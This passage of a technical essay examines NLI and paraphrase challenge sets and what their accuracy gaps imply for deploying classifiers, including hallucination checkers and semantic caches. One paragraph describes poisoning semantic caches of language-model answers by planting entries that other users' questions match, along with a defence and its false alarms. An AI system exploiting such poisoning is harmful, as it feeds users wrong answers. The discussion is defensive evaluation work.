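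Honda and Oka extended the method. They had GPT-4o write a reason for every possible label of each example, including the wrong ones, and prompted the model to consider all of them and choose the label with the most valid reasoning. Suppose the premise is that a man is holding a guitar, and the hypothesis is that he is a musician. The reason for entailment might be that he has a guitar, and the reason for neutral might be that people who aren't musicians hold guitars too. Both reasons appear in the prompt before the answer.

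The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the same model given eight examples without explanations.

| Model | SNLI | HANS | ANLI 1 | ANLI 2 | ANLI 3 | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.7 | +0.8 | +6.7 | +6.6 | +6.1 | −4.8 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −7.1 | +1.6 | +1.4 | +2.3 | +3.0 | −2.4 | +4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −3.2 | +12.4 | +5.7 | +4.2 | +7.8 | +0.5 | +8.3 |
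| Phi-4, 14 billion weights | −5.0 | +3.5 | +5.1 | +3.1 | +2.2 | −10.4 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | +6.6 | +7.0 | +7.7 | +3.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −6.6 |

For the four stronger models, accuracy rises on every challenge set and usually falls on SNLI and QQP. Phi-4 goes from being twelve points less accurate on PAWS than on QQP to being more accurate on PAWS (75.9% against 70.8%). A greater tendency to answer "no" would have this effect, because PAWS has fewer paraphrases than QQP. Honda and Oka give a different but compatible account, attributing the in-domain losses to the generated explanations, which may not follow the conventions of the original labels.

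Most of the gain on ANLI doesn't depend on the explanations. When Honda and Oka gave GPT-4o examples without explanations and added "Let's think step by step", its accuracy rose by more than four points on each round. Including explanations for all the labels added about two more points on each round. Results vary enough between runs that any one of these further gains could be chance, although accuracy rose on all three rounds.

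They also read some of GPT-4o's answers on round 1. Compared with a prompt that explains only the correct label, the fuller prompt led the model to answer "neutral" less often and to infer facts that the premise leaves unstated, such as the year a football player's career ended. Such inferences also caused some of its errors. In one case the model reasoned that a film that had won the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film was not in English, which is sensible but contradicts the ANLI label. Better reasoning will not always raise the score when labels depend on how much outside knowledge an annotator allowed.

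### SNLI-hard

The only result found for a prompted model on SNLI-hard comes from *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025), which replaced each premise with a picture that an image generator had made from it. GPT-4o then labelled the written hypotheses against the picture. The test had 276 hypotheses from the easy part of SNLI and 285 from the hard part.

GPT-4o and a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on NLI data both did considerably worse on the hard part. Ignatev and colleagues suspect that both models react to cues in the hypothesis. GPT-4o might have picked up such cues from SNLI data in its training, or from general habits of language use. Doubtful labels could also explain part of the drop, since they are probably more common among the hard pairs. The pictures add another difficulty because a picture has to settle details that the caption left open. In an earlier experiment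 with the same method, GPT-4o labelled over 90% of contradictions correctly but fewer than half of the neutral pairs.

### Whether the models had already seen the tests

All these test sets have been public for years, so a language model's pretraining text may contain them. Madaan and colleagues checked for this by training two models of their own, with 8 and 70 billion weights, on text they could search. They scored each test pair by the share of its tokens that belong to a run of eight tokens also found in the training text. For a given cutoff, the estimated gain from contamination is

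gain = A_all − A_clean,

where A_all is accuracy on the whole test and A_clean is accuracy on the pairs below the cutoff.

Almost no contaminated pairs were found in HANS. Large parts of SNLI and MNLI shared text with the training data, but this did not raise accuracy, probably because the overlap was in premises taken from public sources. A premise without its hypothesis and label doesn't reveal the answer. The contamination check is inconclusive for ANLI at strict cutoffs because nearly every pair overlaps with the training text, leaving too few clean pairs for a stable comparison.

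The 70-billion-parameter model provides most of the evidence. The smaller one never rose above chance on SNLI, MNLI or HANS during this training, so it had no above-chance accuracy that contamination could explain. The check also provides little evidence about commercial models such as GPT-4o, because outsiders cannot search their training text and their later training may have deliberately included labelled NLI pairs.

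## What the gaps imply for deploying an accurate classifier

A gap measures how much worse a classifier does on one kind of hard input. How much that matters in use depends on how often such inputs arrive. Suppose a share p of the real inputs resembles a challenge set and the rest resembles the in-domain test. The classifier's expected accuracy is then

(1 − p) × A_in + p × A_ch,

which is the same as A_in − p × G. Gupta and colleagues report 92.1% on QQP and 50.8% on PAWS-QQP for T5-11B, the model with the smallest gap on that test. The table applies the formula to these two figures. Its last column gives the share of all errors that fall on the scrambled pairs.

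| Share of inputs like PAWS (p) | Expected accuracy (%) | Errors that come from those inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.7 | 6 |
| 10% | 88.0 | 41 |
| 30% | 79.7 | 73 |

Each additional percentage point of scrambled pairs lowers accuracy by about 0.4 points. When scrambled pairs make up 1% of the total, the loss is smaller than the sampling error of most test sets. At 30%, the classifier makes about two and a half times as many errors as it does on QQP.

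The result holds only if the ordinary inputs are about as hard as QQP's test pairs and the hard ones about as hard as those in PAWS, with the same mix of labels. The mix matters because T5-11B probably classifies nearly all the paraphrases in PAWS-QQP correctly, but fewer than a third of the non-paraphrases. On a site where the two sentences in every scrambled pair differ in meaning, the model's expected accuracy at p = 10% would be about 86%, not 88%.

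### Estimating p from real inputs

A developer can estimate p by drawing a random sample of real inputs and counting those that resemble the challenge set. If 40 of 400 do, p is 10%, give or take three points, and the expected accuracy is 88.0%, give or take 1.2. If none of 300 do, p is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The sample should come from the traffic, not from a list of distinct questions, because a popular question counts every time someone asks it.

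A program can pick out pairs that share nearly all their words, but a person still has to read them. Only about 1,000 of QQP's 400,000 pairs have identical words. Even if all of them counted as hard, the share of hard pairs, p, would be 0.25% and the loss 0.1 points. The share on Quora's site could be quite different, because the dataset is not a representative sample of its questions.

Someone who also labels the sampled inputs with the correct answers can measure accuracy directly, without the formula. With 400 labels, an accuracy near 90% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The formula is then mainly useful for estimating how accuracy would change if the inputs changed.

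Far fewer labels are enough to choose between models that differ a lot. Singhal and colleagues took sets of models with similar in-domain accuracy but different accuracy on a new test, and repeatedly drew ten labelled examples from that test. On three artificial grammar tasks, the model that scored higher on the ten examples was the better one in 90% to 95% of comparisons. Choosing the model with the higher average confidence in its own answers was right in only 51% to 58%, close to chance. They also found the small labelled sample a quick and reliable guide on HANS and PAWS. Ten examples can rank two models, but they give only a very rough estimate of either one's accuracy.

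### When rare inputs still matter

Average accuracy weights all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. For example, a bank's help page might match new questions to old ones, and a customer might ask how to move money from savings to a current account. If the classifier misses a duplicate, the bank answers the same question twice, but if it picks a question about moving money in the other direction, the customer gets instructions for the wrong transfer. At p = 1%, the scrambled pairs cause only 6% of the errors, but if each of those errors does twenty times as much harm as an ordinary one, they cause more than half of the total harm.

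The estimate of p also fails when someone can choose the inputs. A person who wants a false claim to pass an automatic check can write it in the words of the source, as in HANS, and keep trying versions until one passes. For that person p is effectively 100%, whatever it is for everyone else. Accuracy on their inputs can also fall below the challenge-set score, because they can search for harder examples. ANLI's paid writers needed only two or three minutes for each verified error.

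*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on semantic caches, systems that store a language model's answers and reuse them when a similar question arrives. An attacker poisons the cache by planting entries that other people's questions will match. One defence deletes part of a stored question and checks whether the remainder matches the new question better, which would suggest that the deleted part was padding. This check also flags harmless entries. Removing "Please tell me" from a stored question about the longest English word raised its similarity to the new question from 0.939 to 0.986, and only a further check on the stored answer cleared the entry. Defences against rare attacks can therefore interfere with ordinary use, which a developer also has to measure.

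### When only the source changes

Most new inputs differ from the training data simply because they come from a different source. The re-test by Gupta and colleagues included several such changes of source, and the table lists the model that lost the least accuracy on each.

| Trained on | Tested on | In-domain accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the new source (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
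| MNLI | SNLI | 91.5 | 90.2 | −1.3 |
| QQP | Twitter PPDB | 88.8 | 85.6 | −3.2 |
| SNLI | MNLI, matched | 92.2 | 88.9 | −3.3 |
| MNLI | DNLI | 81.7 | 66.9 | −14.8 |
| SNLI | DNLI | 91.2 | 60.4 | −30.9 |

Twitter PPDB is a set of sentence pairs from Twitter that people rated from 1 to 6 for similarity of meaning. Gupta and colleagues left out the pairs rated 3, as the dataset's creators recommend, so the test contains fewer borderline cases than real tweets do. Even so, classifiers trained on the same Quora questions lose about 41 points on PAWS and about three on Twitter PPDB.

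DNLI (Dialogue NLI) consists of sentence pairs from conversations. It wasn't designed to fool classifiers, but SNLI classifiers lose more accuracy on it than on round 1 of ANLI. Informal style probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because classifiers trained on MNLI, which includes telephone calls, also do badly on DNLI. Every MNLI model lost at least 14.8 points, so one with 91.5% in-domain accuracy can score at most about 77%. DNLI may also draw the line between neutral and contradiction differently, in which case some of the errors are differences in labeling convention. That distinction hardly matters to a company that wants DNLI's labels for its chat product. The company could not have predicted the loss from the SNLI score or the good result on MNLI.

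The fourteen pairings on which accurate models lose at most three points include MNLI to SNLI and several between datasets of film, product and restaurant reviews. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers against relying on these pairings, because further work on them is unlikely to reveal much about robustness. They are also of little use for choosing a classifier, because even a small model passes most of them. Models fail on almost all of the pairings for paraphrase identification and for checking claims against evidence, which are close to the two uses discussed below.

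### Why a challenge score is not a forecast

Gupta and colleagues also caution that challenge sets may not reflect typical domain shifts, such as a change of genre. They draw on Arora, Huang and He (2021), who treat challenge sets as a separate kind of unfamiliar text and ask researchers to say which kind they are testing. The Twitter and PAWS results support the caution, since a developer who used the 50.8% score on PAWS to predict performance on tweets would be off by 35 points.

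In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman calls absolute scores "meaningless as measures of model capabilities" on test sets like ANLI, whose writers kept only the examples that fooled a model. Even a careful person could score 0% on a set selected in this way, because people often disagree about NLI labels for good reasons and the set could contain only the pairs on which that person differs from the majority.

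An ANLI score is therefore unsuitable as A_ch in the formula. ANLI's selection has already removed the long, difficult pairs that the model would have got right, so the result would be too pessimistic. HANS and PAWS are safer because their makers did not select pairs by whether a particular classifier failed. Both sets still depend on the templates and word swaps their makers chose, which real inputs may not follow.

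Bowman also has a practical reason for being careful. An operator who can see that their system works well for their purpose has little reason to believe a researcher who says it doesn't understand language, and may then ignore the same researcher's warning about a real harm. The operator can check a specific claim on their own data, such as "This classifier accepts about 70% of scrambled questions as duplicates."

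### Checking generated text against its source

People now use NLI classifiers to check text written by language models. The source document is the premise and the generated text is the hypothesis, and a low probability of entailment suggests that the model made something up (a hallucination). *HalluScan* (2026) describes one such system, which uses the larger DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned on MNLI. A language model splits the text into individual claims, the classifier compares each with the most relevant passage, and the score is one minus the average probability of entailment. Averaging can hide a serious error. If nine claims have a probability of 1 and the tenth has a probability of 0, the score is only 0.1.

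Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, measured how often such a checker is wrong. They used DeBERTa-v3-base fine-tuned on MNLI, FEVER and one of the challenge sets, ANLI. The test data came from HaluEval, which includes plausible but false answers, dialogue replies and summaries written by ChatGPT. About half of the 2,000 test texts for each task are hallucinated. The share of faithful texts wrongly flagged can be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

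| Task | Accuracy (%) | Hallucinated texts flagged (%) | Faithful texts wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 76.8 | 62.5 | 9 |
| Dialogue replies | 63.7 | 78.1 | 50 |
| Summaries | 55.3 | 71.2 | 60 |

Even the best of these results would look worse in practice if, say, 5% of a system's answers were hallucinated. The checker would flag about 3% of all answers correctly and 9% wrongly, so only about one flag in four would be correct. Its accuracy would be 89%, below the 95% achieved by never flagging anything. It could still be useful if a person reads every flagged answer, but it would miss more than a third of the hallucinations.

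The problem with the summaries was simpler, in that the classifier never received the evidence for much of what it was judging. Faujdar and Kadvani gave it only the first 800 characters of each source, although half of the documents have more than 3,458. With 1,600 characters, the chance that it ranked a hallucinated summary above a faithful one rose from 57% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. With 3,200, it fell back to 58% because many inputs were then longer than the model's configured limit.

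Faujdar and Kadvani split the source into pieces, compared every sentence of the summary with every piece, kept the best match for each sentence, and averaged the results. This raised the figure to 68% but required about twenty times as many runs of the classifier. The summaries were still the hardest of the three tasks, but much of the original failure came from how the program prepared the input, which no NLI challenge set would have revealed.

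ANLI's premises come closest to this use because they are whole passages in which most sentences don't affect the label. The edits in SNLI CAD resemble the hallucinations in HaluEval's summaries, which are small factual changes in otherwise correct text. The word-overlap pairs in HANS are also relevant because false answers and replies in HaluEval tend to share more wording with the source than the true ones do. A checker that treats overlap as support will therefore approve the wrong texts.

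That pattern also makes one of the better results doubtful. Faujdar and Kadvani combined the NLI score with a measure of similarity between the text and its source, counting high similarity as a sign of hallucination, and accuracy on answers rose to 80.3%. But the extra signal probably reflects how ChatGPT wrote the false answers for this dataset. A language model's unintended mistakes may not show the same similarity, and the combined checker would then penalise answers for staying close to the source.

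Negation can also make a classifier's contradiction labels hard to interpret. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports an NLI check on summaries that a program had rewritten in several ways. The classifier found few contradictions after most kinds of rewriting but more when the rewriting added negation. The paper interprets this as a sign that the program did introduce negation, not as proof of factual errors. But a classifier that associates "not" with contradiction, the weakness that the Stress Test exposes, would also be expected to produce this result. People would have to read the summaries to determine which explanation is right.

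### Finding duplicate questions

Some semantic caches now use duplicate-question classifiers, and a wrong match sends a user the answer to a different question. *TweakLLM* (2025) describes a test of GPTCache, an open-source cache, in which a fast search finds similar stored questions. Duplicate-question classifiers, including one trained on Quora's pairs, then choose the best match.

A cache uses such a classifier under different conditions from the QQP test. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) points out that a system has to compare a new question with all the earlier ones, and nearly all of those pairs are non-duplicates. The standard datasets are far more balanced. Suppose the search step passes on 50 stored questions, none of them a true duplicate, and the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of such pairs. If its errors are independent,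 the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The search step also removes the easy non-duplicates and keeps the questions with the most similar wording, so the classifier's false-match rate is higher on the pairs that reach it than it would be on all pairs of questions.

Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, measured the effect with 74,265 labelled pairs, 45% of them matches. They first scored each model in the usual way, on how well it ranks the labelled matches above the non-matches. Then they put all the candidate sentences into one cache, let each system pick its own best match, and measured precision, the share of reused answers that were correct. They averaged precision over every possible level of reuse, from answering almost nothing from the cache to answering everything. A perfect system cannot score 1 on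 this measure, because once it has reused the answers for all the true matches, every further reuse is an error. With a share m of true matches, the highest possible score is

m + m × ln(1/m) = m(1 − ln m),

or 0.81 for m = 0.45.

Two of the models were classifiers that took both questions together as input and were trained to output yes or no, much like a classifier fine-tuned on QQP. They scored 0.82 and 0.75 on the usual test but 0.29 and 0.17 in the cache. The best search model scored 0.45 on its own, and adding any of the ten second-stage models lowered that score. More data did not help, since the weaker classifier had trained on 40 million pairs and the other on about one million. Recalibrating the scores couldn't help either, because the measure depends only on their order.

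These figures probably exaggerate the errors somewhat, because Baral and colleagues count a reused answer as correct only if it belongs to the one stored sentence that the dataset pairs with the question. A match with another stored sentence that means the same thing counts as a mistake. This affects all the models, though, so it is unlikely to explain why the two classifiers fell so far behind the plain search.

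PAWS-QQP is the nearest challenge set for questions whose meaning depends on word order. CheckList's tests are closer to another dangerous kind of pair, which differs in one detail, such as a product name or a date. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports an extreme case, with 10,000 artificial requests that share a structure but differ in such details. Every answer that GPTCache reused was wrong. A competing method that adapts the stored answer to the new details answered over 97% of the requests from its cache, with errors in about 2%. Because the requests were artificial and almost all of this kind, the result can be used to estimate A_ch but not p.

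Real traffic can be much easier to classify than a challenge set. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) examines web searches with the permitted error rate set at 1%. Of the searches with at least 20 paraphrases in the data, 96% could reuse an earlier answer. But 30% of all searches have no paraphrase in the data, so any match for them would be wrong. A low limit on errors makes more sense here than a target for accuracy, because a cache that rejects a match can still send the question to the language model.

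### Testing before deployment

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that very high accuracy on a task is a good sign that a model is ready for use. That is a fair reason to spend less effort testing rewordings that preserve meaning. A developer still has to test inputs where a small change reverses the correct answer, and can do so in the following order.

1. Collect a few hundred real inputs and read them before choosing any tests. A cache for questions about routes, transfers or sports results needs PAWS, and a checker for contracts needs tests of negation, "unless" and numbers. A test of photo captions adds little in either case. Run the whole system, including the steps that search for candidates or shorten documents.

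2. When comparing training methods, train each with several random seeds, because single runs can differ widely on sets such as HANS. Then test the exact model that will go into use. Another run's good score is no guarantee for this one.

3. Report accuracy separately for each label, beside the score for always giving the most frequent answer. Use the proportions expected in real use and not those of the test set, since a checker with 77% accuracy on balanced data can be worse than no checker when hallucinations are rare.

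4. Read a sample of the errors and check the labels. Set aside the pairs whose labels are wrong or arguable, and see how much of the gap remains. Some disagreements will show that the users want a different convention from the one in the training data, in which case the developer needs to relabel data.

5. Estimate p and compare it with the largest share that the application can tolerate. If accuracy must be at least A_min, that share is (A_in − A_min) / G. For T5-11B on Quora questions and a minimum of 90%, it is 2.1 / 41.3, or about 5%. Where some errors cost much more than others, do the same calculation with costs.

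If 5 of 300 sampled pairs are scrambled questions, their share p is probably below 4%, and the classifier meets the 90% requirement. If 30 of 300 are, it does not, and the developer can restrict its use, for instance by sending every pair with nearly identical wording to a person or a larger model. This reduces the saving, because many of those pairs are true duplicates that the classifier would have got right. Retraining is better when suitable examples exist, as they do for scrambled questions. The developer should then test the retrained model on hard pairs from a different source, preferably the application's own traffic.
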